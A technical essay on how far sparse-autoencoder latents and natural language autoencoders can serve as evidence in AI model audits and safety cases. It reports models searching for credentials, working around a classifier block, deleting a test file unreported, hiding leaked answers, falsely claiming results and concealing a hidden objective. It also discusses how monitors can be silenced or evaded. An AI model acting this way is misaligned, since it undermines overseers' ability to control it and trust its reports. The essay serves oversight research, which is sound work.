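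Whether the result supports the label depends on what other labels would predict. Suppose the latent labeled "Fake or suspicious content" actually tracks suspicion of the user. Subtracting it should still make the model more compliant, and might also reduce remarks about testing. The observed result is much more probable under either explanation than if the latent were irrelevant, but the likelihood ratio between the two explanations is close to 1, however large the effect.

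A better test would use a case where the two explanations predict different results. Researchers could subtract the latent when a suspicious user makes a harmful request in a setting that the model treats as real. If the latent tracks evaluation awareness, subtracting it should change little, but if it tracks suspicion, the model should become more compliant. The colour-code question was this kind of test for the two "green" latents, because it distinguished a latent for the colour's name from one for its numerical code.

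Even a correct label does not show that the latent influences the model when nobody is steering it. Anthropic examined this separately in 1,000 unsteered responses from an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Among responses that did not mention testing, the activity of the four original latents predicted misbehavior slightly better than chance. Activity measured only on the prompts, before the model began to respond, was a weaker predictor. The team concluded that the latents explain a small part of the variation in misconduct. This relationship may not be causal, because the more artificial scenarios may also have been less tempting.

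To say that a latent contributed to a particular response, a researcher has to establish that it was present, usually by reading it with the encoder. A latent just below its cutoff might then look irrelevant even though its direction was affecting the output. The replacement that attribution approximates avoids this problem. For the few top-ranked latents, researchers could do the replacement exactly, setting the activation's component along each latent's direction to its average value and measuring how the probability of the original response changes. This tests the amount that was actually present, without a cutoff and without pushing the model far beyond its normal range.

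## Latents as evidence in audits of models

In an audit, investigators look for dangerous or deceptive behaviour in a model, often before its release. Investigators at Anthropic have used latents to choose which transcripts to read, to interpret a model's behaviour in a transcript, and to support claims about what the model knew. The natural-text argument supports these uses only if nobody chose the text with the latents in mind, which is harder to establish in an audit than with old news articles.

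### Who might want to mislead an auditor

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative from adversarial settings. In a cooperative setting, everyone wants the same thing, as when engineers debug their own system. In an adversarial setting, the provider of an explanation may gain by misleading its recipient. Their main example is a bank that must explain a refused loan to an applicant who may contest the refusal.

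The bank doesn't need to lie, because it can choose among different explanations of the same decision. Bordt and colleagues applied four methods of measuring how much each fact about a person contributed to a decision, and got markedly different answers for the same person and decision. They also looked at explanations that name a change that would have reversed the decision, such as a higher income. On a standard German credit dataset they found more than 100 of these for each person, so a bank could pick a harmless one. They conclude that such explanations are unsuitable in adversarial settings, and that examiners would usually do better to test the decisions directly.

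An SAE gives a developer similar freedom to pick the layer, the dictionary, the latents to report and their labels. Two training runs on the same data can also produce partly different latents. The analogy is imperfect because the methods in the loan example only relate decisions to inputs, whereas researchers can test a latent by steering with it. But outsiders can't run this test when the developer keeps the model and the dictionary private.

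A developer that audits its own model wants to find flaws but also wants to release the model, so its unflattering findings are somewhat more credible than its favorable ones. Users may also try to fool a monitor. A model with a hidden goal would itself have a stake in the audit's result, and it would also write much of the text that auditors examine.

### Whether audit inputs are natural text

In an automated audit, one model writes prompts to provoke misbehaviour in another. These prompts count as natural text, however contrived the scenarios are, because they are not chosen to activate particular latents. This changes if the auditing model can see the latents while it works. Suppose it tries 20 prompts and reports the one that activated a "deception" latent. If the latent activates by mistake on 1% of prompts, there is an 18% chance that at least one of the 20 will activate it. The auditor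 has in effect run a crude search for prompts that activate the latent, and should repeat the reading on new prompts before treating it as evidence of deception.

The searches by Li and colleagues needed gradients and the dictionary. A model doing an ordinary task has access to neither, so it probably can't suppress a latent on purpose. But latents can still be wrong on the model's long transcripts. A coding transcript may contain tens of thousands of tokens of commands, error messages and file contents, unlike most of the texts used to label a latent, and its length gives the latent many chances to activate by mistake. A latent that activates by mistake on one token in 100,000 would do so at least once in about 39% of 50,000-token transcripts.

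Text from a model in training needs the most care, because if developers rewarded the model for keeping a latent inactive, training might find a way to do that without changing the associated behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected partners, says that the company never used latents as a direct training signal. The company did sometimes fix training problems that latents had revealed. These fixes create a much weaker pressure of the same kind, because problems that don't activate the latents are more likely to remain.

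The model also changes during training while the SAE's dictionary stays the same. Anthropic trained its SAE on one snapshot and found that the causal effects of individual latents often changed during post-training. A label that was right for the snapshot may be less accurate for later versions or for a compressed model.

### A game with a known answer

In most audits, nobody knows what the model is hiding, or whether it is hiding anything. In 2025, Marks and colleagues created an exception by training a hidden objective into a model and having teams search for it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, including Marks, gave this task to AI agents in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). They note that success at the task had previously depended crucially on access to the training data.

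The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its training data included synthetic documents about an invented Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, the models that score an AI's responses during training. The biases included a preference for recipes that contain chocolate and an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal why. To win, an auditor had to find that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited reward models' errors.

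An earlier automated version of the audit, by Bricken and co-workers, is the clearest test of what latents contributed. Agents succeeded with an SAE trained on data that included the synthetic documents and failed with one trained without them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the successful SAE may have acted as an elaborate search engine for incriminating documents.

They therefore trained their own SAE on generic data only, and compared it with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in ordinary prose. An NLA consists of two language models that start as copies of the audited model. The first, called the activation verbalizer, receives an activation h and writes a short text z about it. The second receives only the text and tries to recover the activation. Training adjusts both to reduce the average squared error

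L = E‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the recovered activation. Like an SAE, an NLA learns by reconstructing activations, but it has to squeeze them through a few paragraphs of text instead of a list of latents. Nothing in the formula requires the text to be true, or even readable. To start the models off with readable prose, the team first trained them on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. The finished NLAs accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

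The auditing agents, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, could talk to the target model and had different combinations of the other tools. Access to an NLA helped them find the cause both when they had no access to the training data and when they could search all of it. The SAE did not reliably help with any combination of tools. Its latents revealed individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea of reward-model bias that connected those habits.

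The latents supported accurate claims that concepts were present in the model, but an auditor who inferred from them that the model had no concept of reward-model bias would have been wrong. This mistake could have happened even if every latent were robust, because the dictionary had no clear latent for the concept, which the model had learned from documents missing from the SAE's training data.

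Agents could solve the game by searching the data, without any internal readings. Those that could search only the pretraining data, which contained the synthetic documents, often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. They did better than agents that could search everything, because those agents assumed that the problem came from later training and looked there. The NLA did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found. It mainly helped them explain habits that had already shown up in conversation.

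The comparison is somewhat unfair to the SAE. The NLA started as a copy of the target model, so it already contained what the target had learned about the invented paper, while the SAE was trained only on generic text. NLAs would have the same advantage in a real audit. The choice of layer is less realistic, because the team used one just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had already found a latent for reward-model bias. When NLAs were trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, their output mentioned specific biases but not reward models, and an auditor who did not know the answer might well have picked that layer.

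### Scanning the training of Claude Mythos Preview

In its audit of Mythos Preview, Anthropic used an SAE at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The team started with a list of concepts that included deception, reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended), unsafe behaviour, evaluation awareness and distress. For each concept, an automated pipeline wrote contrasting pairs of texts and used them to find matching latents. The team also added latents it had noticed in individual transcripts.

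During post-training, the audit periodically sampled transcripts and recorded the highest value that each chosen latent reached in each transcript. It flagged a transcript if this value was in the top 1% relative to a calibration set. A Claude model then sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters and discarded those where the latent was active for a harmless reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing a story about it. After another filter for worrying behaviour, people read the most concerning clusters.

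The calibration solves the problem of length for any single latent but not for a long list of them. A mistake that occurs in many ordinary transcripts raises that latent's threshold, but if 30 latents each flag 1% of ordinary transcripts independently, together they flag 26%. The audit therefore relies heavily on the later filters, which check the model's behavior as well as its latents.

For example, the scan found a transcript in which a "strategic manipulation" latent was active while the model searched the file system for anything related to scoring and eventually found the grading criteria. Anthropic presents such cases as evidence that these methods can be useful for monitoring training. They show that the scan can find real problems, but not how much better it is than random sampling, because the examples were filtered for bad behaviour. To measure that, someone would have to read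 a random set of unflagged transcripts and count how many contain similar behaviour.

### A search for credentials

The best-supported detailed case comes from an early version of Mythos Preview. A user asked it to fix a bug and submit a signed change, but it lacked the credentials to sign. When it reported this, the user replied that it had signed changes before. The model then looked through a supervising program's settings and open files, searched the disk for access tokens, and finally tried to extract tokens from that program's memory.

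A latent for security risks and data leaks activated when the model first inspected the running program, and grew stronger during the memory scan. Another, for unsafe or risky code, peaked when the model suggested low-level tools for copying the program's memory. A near-tie at the cutoff is a poor explanation for latents that activate repeatedly and grow stronger as the actions become more serious. For the same transcript, the activation verbalizer produced a description of a "risky" attempt to extract secrets from a running process.

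Anthropic concludes only that the model represented its actions as possibly unsafe, and says that neither tool clearly shows the model knew they were wrong. The team also steered the model with the unsafe-code latent. Adding the latent's direction strongly reduced the search for credentials, often because the model stopped, called the task unsafe and refused. Subtracting it also reduced the search, but the model then continued the task by ordinary means.

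Anthropic's explanation is that the latent carries both the idea of the risky action and a negative attitude to it. On this account, the model doesn't think of the search without the idea, and it refuses if the negative attitude is strong enough. In support, the team found that the ten emotion directions most similar to the latent were all negative and agitated, with "hateful" among the closest. But the similarity was only 0.13, and emotion directions that resemble each other would tend to appear in such a list together. The steering is better evidence because it shows that the direction affects whether the model looks for credentials, which a latent that only recorded the subject of the text might not do. This evidence would be stronger if an equally large push along an unrelated latent left the search unchanged.

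In another transcript, a safety classifier blocked the model from adding a dangerous permissions setting to a script. The model agreed that the block was right, then planned a version of the script that would let the user add the setting at launch. Latents for evasion, secrecy and policy violations became active as it wrote this plan, although the text mentioned none of these things. The verbalizer, however, described the model as regarding its workaround as legitimate. Anthropic reconciles the two by saying that the latents tracked the model's getting round a check, not a belief that this was wrong. On this account, the latents' labels were reasonable, but someone who read only the latents might wrongly conclude that the model was knowingly deceiving its overseers.

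### How far a verbalizer can corroborate a latent

A verbalizer is most useful for detecting faults in the encoder. If a latent became active only because its score narrowly passed a cutoff, that would not make the verbalizer mention the same concept, because the verbalizer takes the whole activation as input and uses none of the SAE's cutoffs. So if the verbalizer's description matches the latent's label, that is good evidence that the activation contains something related to the label.

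Verbalizers are also fallible, because they invent things. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked verbalizers' claims about the text the model had just read, where the truth is known. The verbalizers made false claims at a substantial rate, which stayed about the same throughout training. Claims about general themes were more reliable than specific ones. For example, a verbalizer correctly recognised a text about Korean historical records but named a source that the text did not contain. Claims repeated at neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true, so the team gives more weight to repeated themes than to striking details.

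These checks cover claims about the text but, as the team notes, not claims about what the model is thinking. Agreement with latents has a similar limit. Both tools interpret the same activation, so if the transcript describes credential theft, both will probably produce words about theft whatever the model's attitude. Their agreement can support a claim about the subject even when both are wrong about the motive.

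Latents can also corroborate a verbalizer. In a test of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The verbalizer's output suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on it instead of the tool. In an attribution graph of the answer, a latent for "ends with 91" was active on the original problem and outweighed one for "ends in 92" on the tool's result. Both methods therefore support the claim that the model's answer came from its own calculation, without establishing whether it meant to deceive.

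Sometimes only one of the tools finds anything. In one case, Mythos Preview was told not to modify test files, but it deleted one and didn't mention this in its final report. The verbalizer's output mentioned a grader on about 10% of the tokens, but no latent for grader awareness was active. Anthropic trusted the verbalizer and suggested that the dictionary might be too small to include such a latent. That is plausible, given what happened in the hidden-objective game, but the task's instructions had described how the model would earn its reward, so the verbalizer may partly have been repeating them.

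In another transcript, Anthropic gave inactive latents more weight. The model had to work without reading certain database records, but while fixing an unrelated problem it ran a query that was too broad and returned the answer. The model then used the answer and hid that it had done so. No concerning latents were active when it wrote the query, which Anthropic took as a sign that the query was accidental.

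One reason to give inactivity more weight in the database transcript than in the other case is that latents for cheating and for having privileged information became active later in that transcript. The dictionary could evidently represent those concepts in that context, so the latents' earlier inactivity is more informative than the absence of a latent that might not exist. But it is still weak evidence unless someone has measured how often these latents are active when a model cheats deliberately. Because the finding favours the model, a sceptical reader will also want more support for it than for the findings against the model.

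### Reading the top ten of a million latents

Some latents in these case studies have very specific labels, such as "theft rationalization". *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview card, lists one latent as number 1,655,515, so the dictionary probably has more than 1.6 million latents. With that many to choose from, an auditor can find an incriminating label in almost any transcript.

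Suppose a model does nothing wrong in a long transcript, and 20,000 different latents are active at some point in it. Suppose also that the labels are very good, and only one latent in 1,000 has a label that suggests wrongdoing when the latent responds to something harmless. Then 20 of the active latents will have such labels, and an auditor who reads the ten most alarming labels will see ten wrong ones.

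The false labels may also seem to confirm each other. Something ordinary in the transcript, such as a series of failed commands, may activate several related latents whose labels all concern stealth or evasion. Because these latents respond to the same thing, ten of them provide little more evidence than one.

Ranking latents by score does not remove the problem. A latent can rank high because the model is misbehaving, or because the latent's label leaves out something common in the transcripts under study. The rarer the misbehaviour, the more of the top-ranked latents will be there because of incomplete labels. This may be one reason why a latent for colons after field names reached the top ten in the tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. An auditor would not mistake that label for evidence of misconduct, but would be much less likely to notice the error if a latent that responds to colons were labelled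 "concealment".

The best protection is to compare a suspicious transcript with matched ones. If an auditor finds 20 alarming latents in it and about 20 in similar transcripts where the model behaved well, the 20 are not evidence of bad behavior. Another protection is to choose the latents before reading the transcripts, as Anthropic mostly did for its large scan. A latent noticed by chance also becomes fair evidence when the team tests it on transcripts that played no part in the choice. The team had more freedom in the case studies, because it could start from a transcript already known to be bad and pick the latents that seemed to explain it.

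### Which tools later audits use

Anthropic used similar monitoring for Claude Opus 4.7, but its later system cards in 2026 rely on NLAs. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, places its analysis of the model's internals in a section on the reliability of the alignment assessment. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, describes the method Anthropic used for both releases. An investigator based on Claude reads a transcript with the help of an NLA and looks for places where the model's internal state differs from what it wrote.

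| Model | SAE latents | Other readings of activations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Ranked by change during training, then used for steering | Directions from contrasting prompts, used for steering |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Used to scan training transcripts, interpret cases and steer | Verbalizer for interpreting cases and measuring evaluation awareness; contrasting prompts for steering against it |
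| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | None in the published method | NLA for interpreting flagged transcripts |

Auditors also used latents to help choose which Mythos Preview transcripts to read, but for Mythos 5.1, behavioural monitoring had already flagged most of the transcripts they read. One likely reason is the compute that NLAs require. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so a full reading of a 50,000-token transcript would take 25 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it infeasible to run NLAs on every token of a large training run, whereas SAEs and linear probes might need little enough compute.

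The new order makes the audit less dependent on fragile latents, but it can miss misconduct that leaves no visible trace. In the published examples, behaviour alone was often enough to reveal the misconduct. In one, an early snapshot of Mythos 5.1 wrote that its game strategy "wins decisively" in its test runs, but it had no way to run code in that conversation, so a careful reader could tell that the claim was false. Based on the NLA output, the model seemed to represent the result as made up, which suggests a lie rather than a confused memory.

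Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) include early work on SAEs that use averages over a whole turn of conversation. Averaging might make the readings more stable, since a latent would no longer depend on a single token, but it could also dilute a brief sign of deception in a long answer.

### Leads, counts and claims about intent

Suppose an auditor uses a latent to find leads, and 1% of transcripts contain serious misconduct. With the sensitivity of 60% and false-positive rate of 1% used earlier, 38% of flagged transcripts would contain misconduct. If unfamiliar text halves the sensitivity and triples the false-positive rate, that figure falls to 9%, but a reviewer would still find misconduct nine times as often as by reading at random. The reviewer then judges each flagged transcript on what it contains, so a false lead only wastes time. Missed misconduct is the more serious problem,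 because 70% of the bad transcripts would go unflagged and nobody would have a reason to open them.

Counting how often a latent is active across many transcripts requires more. If a latent has sensitivity s and false-positive rate f, and it is active on a share r of transcripts, the share that really contain the concept is

p = (r − f) / (s − f)

With r = 4% and s = 60%, the estimate is 5.1% if f is 1%, 1.8% if f is 3%, and zero if f is 4%. When misconduct is rare, a raw count may therefore consist mostly of false positives. Comparisons between models are safer. If the latent is active on 4% of transcripts from one model and 7% from another, the estimated difference is between 5.0 and 5.4 percentage points for any f from 0 to 4%, because most of the false positives cancel.

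Errors cancel out of a comparison only if their rates are the same in both groups. Fragile latents that flip at random do little harm, but a latent that fails more often on code than on conversation would produce a difference that isn't real. The same problem affects verbalizers. Mythos Preview showed some evaluation awareness in 7.6% of audit turns, and Anthropic's verbalizer found signs of it in most of those turns. In real coding sessions, it found signs in about 0.3% of turns. The gap is too wide to dismiss easily, but Anthropic warns that false signs could be more common in higher-stakes real situations, which would resemble the audits more closely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise recommend using such counts to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model believes something.

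A claim about intent that rests on a latent alone is much weaker than either. During training, Mythos Preview had to make a code change that involved deleting files, but a bug left it without a tool for deleting them. It emptied the files instead, which was a valid solution. While it considered this, a latent labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active, and Anthropic said the model represented its disregard of the implied restriction as morally wrong. The company's practical concern was that training on the episode might teach the model to ignore restrictions. A mistaken reading would do little harm in this case, since the worst result would be to discard a harmless episode.

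The latent is hard to interpret as evidence about the model's conscience. It might reflect a judgement that emptying the files was wrong, but it might equally respond to any awkward workaround, or to the episode's resemblance to stories in which people feel guilty. Any of these would activate the latent, so its activity barely favours one explanation over another. Researchers could distinguish them by repeating the episode with an instruction that explicitly allows the model to empty the files. A latent for wrongdoing should then become inactive, while a latent for workarounds should stay active. Researchers could also show the model a record of another programmer emptying the files without permission, to test whether the latent responds only to the model's own conduct or to anyone's.

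## Safety arguments that rest on a latent staying silent

When a "guilt" latent is active, an auditor at least has a passage to read and an experiment to run, but has neither when the latent is silent. Yet a developer would most like to cite silence, because in a safety case they have to argue that something is absent, for example that the model isn't planning sabotage or helping a user build a weapon.

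Fragility weakens claims that a latent stayed silent more than any other kind of claim. Li and colleagues' searches were generally better at silencing latents than at activating chosen ones, although they usually failed to silence the most active latents. Claims of absence also leave less room for error than leads for further investigation do, since a single miss may defeat a safety argument.

### How much a silence is worth

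Let s be a latent's sensitivity and f its false-positive rate. The likelihood ratio of a silence is

P(silent | concept present) / P(silent | concept absent) = (1 − s) / (1 − f)

Silence is no evidence if the ratio is 1, and strong evidence of absence if the ratio is near 0. With the earlier figures of 60% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate, the ratio is 0.40 / 0.99, or about 0.4. An auditor who thought there was a 10% chance that a model was planning sabotage would lower that estimate to 4.3% after seeing one silent latent.

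The false-positive rate hardly matters here, since reducing it from 1% to 0.01% leaves the ratio at 0.40. A high label score doesn't help much either, because it doesn't measure sensitivity.

Monitoring more latents would help most if they failed independently, but latents from one dictionary are unlikely to. If ten latents each missed 40% of cases independently, their ratios would multiply to about 0.0001, and silence from all ten would lower the 10% to about 1 in 80,000. But latents from one dictionary read the same activation, were trained on the same data, and cannot represent what the SAE leaves in its error term. If the concept lies in the error term, all ten miss it, and their silence is no stronger evidence than the silence of one.

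Real cases probably fall somewhere in between. Let q be the probability that a shared cause silences all ten latents when the concept is present, and let m be each latent's miss rate the rest of the time. Then

P(all ten silent | concept present) = q + (1 − q) · m¹⁰

The second term is tiny, so the result is almost exactly q. In this table each latent still misses 40% of cases overall:

| Latents that stay silent | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the concept, from 10% |
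|---|---|---|
| One | 0.40 | 4.3% |
| Ten, with independent misses | 0.0001 | 0.001% |
| Ten, with a 1% chance of a shared failure | 0.01 | 0.1% |
| Ten, with a 5% chance of a shared failure | 0.06 | 0.6% |
| Ten that always miss together | 0.40 | 4.3% |

Even a 1% chance of a shared failure makes the evidence about a hundred times weaker than independence would suggest, and an eleventh latent from the same dictionary would add almost nothing. Combining latents with a linear probe, a dictionary for another layer or a review of the transcript should help more, because these methods have partly different weaknesses. They can still share some failures. For example, if a model sabotaged an experiment but represented this as ordinary debugging, no reading of its activations would find a plan for sabotage.

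All of this holds only if nobody chose the inputs to keep the latent silent. If an attacker can silence the latent on a share a of the harmful texts that would otherwise activate it, the sensitivity falls from s to s(1 − a). If a is 30%, roughly the rate at which Li and colleagues silenced the most active latents, a sensitivity of 60% falls to 42% and the ratio rises from 0.40 to 0.59. If a is 90%, the sensitivity falls to 6% and the ratio rises to 0.95, so the latent's silence is almost no evidence that a text is harmless.

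The same attack weakens the evidence less when the claim is that a concept is present. With a sensitivity of 6% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the latent is still six times as likely to be active when the concept is present as when it is absent.

The more sensitive a latent is, the more an attack can weaken the evidence from its silence. A latent with a sensitivity of 99% would have a ratio of 0.01 on natural text, and an attacker who succeeded only 30% of the time would raise that to 0.31. A developer who measured the latent carefully on natural text and relied on that measurement against such an attacker would overstate the evidence by a factor of about 30.

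### A safety case built on silence

Roger Grosse, of Anthropic, outlined such an argument in *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024). ASL-4 was a level in Anthropic's safety policy for models that might cause catastrophic harm through misuse or by acting on their own. Only one of the sketches rests on interpretability; another rests on controls around the model, and the third on the incentives that training gives it. Grosse presented them as hypothetical examples, not company policy, and wrote that none fully addressed the risk of sabotage.

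In the interpretability sketch, the developer uses SAEs or similar techniques to find two groups of features. High-concern features, such as an intent to carry out a harmful plan, should almost never be active in ordinary use. Medium-concern features, such as deception, are a problem only in some contexts. The developer monitors both groups while people use the model. If high-concern features are active "more than a handful of times", the developer withdraws the model and returns to a weaker one. The central claim is that the model could not sabotage the organisation or undermine its oversight without triggering this monitoring and a detailed analysis of the session.

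Most of the alarming latents Anthropic has since described would be in the medium group. *White-Box Interpretability* lists latents in Claude Mythos Preview for "rootkit/backdoor" and "avoiding suspicion". The first should be active whenever the model helps someone remove malicious software, and the second whenever it writes a spy novel.

The withdrawal rule requires a very low false positive rate. If people use the model in 100 million harmless sessions and a handful means five, the latent can be active by mistake in at most 1 session in 20 million. At the 1% rate used above, it would be active in 1 million of those sessions.

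A developer could reduce false alarms by raising the latent's cutoff, but the latent would then miss more true cases and exceed the cutoff by less in those it still caught. A higher cutoff therefore makes silence weaker evidence, even though it makes alarms more convincing. If it lowered the sensitivity from 60% to 20%, for example, the likelihood ratio of a silence would be 0.8.

Spoofing is also a problem, because a few users who managed to activate a high-concern latent could force the withdrawal of a harmless model. The developer would therefore want to exclude sessions where someone was trying to trigger the alarm. This is reasonable, but a developer that wants to keep its model in service could use the exclusion to dismiss real alarms.

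### Validation on deliberately misaligned models

Grosse proposed testing the monitoring on model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately made misaligned. If the chosen latents are active when these models misbehave, that is evidence that the monitoring can detect misbehaviour. If removing a latent also stops the misbehaviour, that is evidence that the latent contributed to it.

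This evidence doesn't establish the central claim that sabotage is impossible without the monitored latents. Removing a latent can show that one model needed it for one kind of misconduct, but another model might reach the same result through a different latent or through something the dictionary doesn't contain. The experiments of Goel and colleagues give a mild example, in which one latent for "green" mattered when the question was about grass and another when it was about a colour code.

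The number of model organisms also limits what the test can establish. If the monitoring catches all of 30 organisms, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%, at a 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 organisms without a miss. Testing 300 variations on one training recipe would provide much weaker evidence than testing 300 independently made organisms, because the monitoring might catch all the variations for the same reason.

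The sketch does include a harder test, a red-blue game in which one team tries to produce a model that misbehaves in a particular context without being detected, and the other team tries to catch it. The model might be a sleeper agent, which behaves normally until it encounters a trigger. This part of the sketch deals most directly with fragility, because the attacking team can look for the detector's weak points. A win for the defenders is stronger evidence the harder the attackers tried and the more they knew about the dictionary.

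One reader of the sketch pointed out that its logic doesn't need latents. The developer could instead use one classifier for catastrophic behaviour and another for moderately bad behaviour, and validate both on the same model organisms. This may well be the better choice for concepts with plenty of examples, since a linear probe clearly beat single latents at detecting harmful requests in the DeepMind experiments. The main attraction of a dictionary is that it might contain a latent for something nobody has examples of.

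### How to find a latent that should never be active

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, an interpretability researcher, asked Grosse how anyone would find the high-concern features. By definition they are almost never active on harmless outputs, and an SAE generally learns only features that occur in its training data. Labelling has the same problem because it starts from texts that activate the latent.

Goldowsky-Dill considered several ways around this. A developer could train the SAE on the model as it was before safety training and hope the latents carry over. But a latent's effects can change during later training, so someone would have to recheck them in the final model.

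Another option is to record the model's activations while it processes transcripts of harmful behaviour that it did not produce. But the resulting latent may represent harmful behaviour in general rather than the model's own intention to engage in it. Such a latent would be active on many harmless sessions and might be silent when the model pursued a plan of its own.

The developer could also tell the model to misbehave. Goldowsky-Dill thought this probably couldn't be enough for high-concern features, because nobody should release a model that takes catastrophic actions when instructed to. Steering the model toward bad behaviour might work, but Goldowsky-Dill was unsure how to train a dictionary on a steered model and then apply it to the unsteered one.

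Medium-concern features are easier because the model can display them harmlessly. For example, it may lie when playing a dishonest car salesman or a game of Mafia, where some players must deceive the others. A latent found in these settings might also be active when the model assures a programmer that code with a hidden backdoor is safe. Goldowsky-Dill wanted developers to test this transfer empirically, and expected that they could get enough evidence to think it likely but would struggle to become highly confident.

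When a safety argument relies on a latent staying silent, the difference between "likely" and "highly confident" matters a great deal. Suppose the developer is 80% sure that a deception latent carries over to real sabotage. If it does, its sensitivity is 90%, and if it doesn't, its sensitivity is zero. The latent then has a 28% chance of staying silent during sabotage (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1). Even if it never missed when it carried over, that chance would only fall to 20%. Adding more latents found in car-salesman stories wouldn't help much either, because the same doubt about transfer applies to all of them.

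Realistic model organisms would reduce the doubt, but they are hard to obtain. Goldowsky-Dill thought researchers could train models on poisoned data but would find it difficult to make realistic schemers, which are models that pursue hidden goals of their own. Developers could instead wait until they caught a real schemer and study it, which Goldowsky-Dill called a risky game.

Grosse agreed that finding high-concern features was an open problem that might not be solved. Grosse suggested that if individual features proved too weak as signs of malign behaviour, the monitoring could use circuits, which are groups of connected features, or a rule that combines several features. For example, an alarm might go off only when a feature for intending harm is active and a feature for attributing the thoughts to a fictional character is not.

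The combined rule would prevent many false alarms from fiction, but it adds another way to miss real cases. If the harm latent has a sensitivity of 60% and the fiction latent wrongly activates in 10% of real cases, the rule's sensitivity is about 54%. The fragility of both latents now matters, since the rule fails if the harm latent drops out or the fiction latent wrongly activates.

Later work has continued to build on theoretical sketches of this kind. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) compares safety cases from the alignment field with the methods engineers use to assure safety in other industries, and finds significant limitations even in research that draws on those methods. Its case study, on deceptive alignment and dangerous weapons capabilities, draws on existing sketches. New sketches could easily repeat a gap as basic as the one Goldowsky-Dill found, unless each one states how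 its authors would find the latents.

### Who could make a latent silent

In misuse cases, the user is the one with a reason to silence a latent. An attack is much harder if the company keeps the model's weights and the dictionary private, but it is still possible because disruptive tokens partly carry over between models. But in the sabotage cases Grosse had in mind, the user may be innocent and unaware of what the model is doing.

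In these safety arguments, the concern is that the model itself might manipulate its activations. Grosse's sketch assumes that a model could not work out how to do this without a training signal that taught it to, because it would take capabilities well beyond what Anthropic considered plausible. Grosse acknowledges in a note that a real safety case would have to justify this assumption, and that nobody yet had a clear idea how to do so.

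One reader proposed asking Claude to write a travel guide to San Francisco while keeping the Golden Gate Bridge latent as inactive as possible, and seeing whether larger models do better. The test would need a control, because a model could keep the latent inactive by writing about Chinatown without representing the bridge at all. The worrying outcome would be a guide that describes the bridge in detail while the latent stays inactive. Even that would show only that the model can do this when asked, not that it would do so unprompted.

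Training can silence a latent without the model intending it. Suppose a model cheats in two ways, equally often. A latent catches 90% of the first kind and 30% of the second, so its sensitivity is 60%. Suppose also that training gives a reward of 1 for a cheat the latent misses and 0 for one it catches. The first kind then receives an average reward of 0.1 and the second 0.7, so the second becomes more common. If it eventually replaces the first, the sensitivity falls to 30% and the likelihood ratio of a silence rises from 0.40 to 0.71, even though the latent and its cutoff have not changed. In experiments, models have learned to evade detectors built on their activations.

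Grosse therefore lists not training against the measurements as a precaution. The rule about withdrawing the model also helps, compared with fixing whatever set off the alarm. Suppose 10 of 100 candidate models are misaligned and a monitor catches 6 of them. If the developer discards every model that sets off the alarm, about 4 of the remaining 93 are misaligned, or 4.3%. If the developer instead retrains the flagged models until the latent stops activating, and this fixes half of the misaligned ones but hides the problem in the others, 7 of the 100 models are misaligned and all 100 pass the monitor.

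Anthropic addresses this kind of pressure in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which has a section on contamination and "Goodharting", the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people optimise for it. The clearest example so far involves a model's written reasoning, not its latents. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's next risk report, from August 2026, disclosed that this reasoning had been exposed to grading pressure "quite a lot". If a grader that affects the model's rewards can see the reasoning, training may favour reasoning that looks good to the grader. A clean result from a later monitor is then weaker evidence than it seems.

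### What developers' safety arguments rely on

Anthropic's published safety arguments are structured differently from Grosse's sketch. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes the company's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. The 60-page report took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and covered nine representative pathways to catastrophe. The team found that the standard approach, which makes one large argument each for capability, alignment and control, was inadequate for current models, so it used a few dozen smaller claims instead.

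Interpretability has had a modest role in this kind of argument. In a later sabotage report, Anthropic listed "exploratory" interpretability work as one of several supports for the claim that the model could not undermine its own alignment assessment. The others included the model's limited reliability on complex tasks, tests of its ability to carry out sabotage, and exercises with model organisms. Unlike Grosse's sketch, an argument like this can still hold if a latent fails.

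Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight main claims about misalignment, none of them about a latent. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. Other claims depend on this one. Anthropic says it has not observed severe misalignment across a wide range of situations, and reasons that it probably would have if it existed, because the models are probably unable to hide it.

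This reasoning has the same form as an inference from a silent latent, except that the detector is Anthropic's oversight as a whole. It depends on the claim about covert capabilities, just as an inference from a latent depends on the latent's sensitivity. The lack of evidence is reassuring if that claim is right but means little otherwise.

The limitations Anthropic lists would mostly affect many methods at once. The models might have stronger covert capabilities, or recognise tests more often, than the company believes. Relevant capabilities might also change suddenly as models grow. In the notation used for the ten latents, these all contribute to q, and more tests of the same kind would do little to reduce them.

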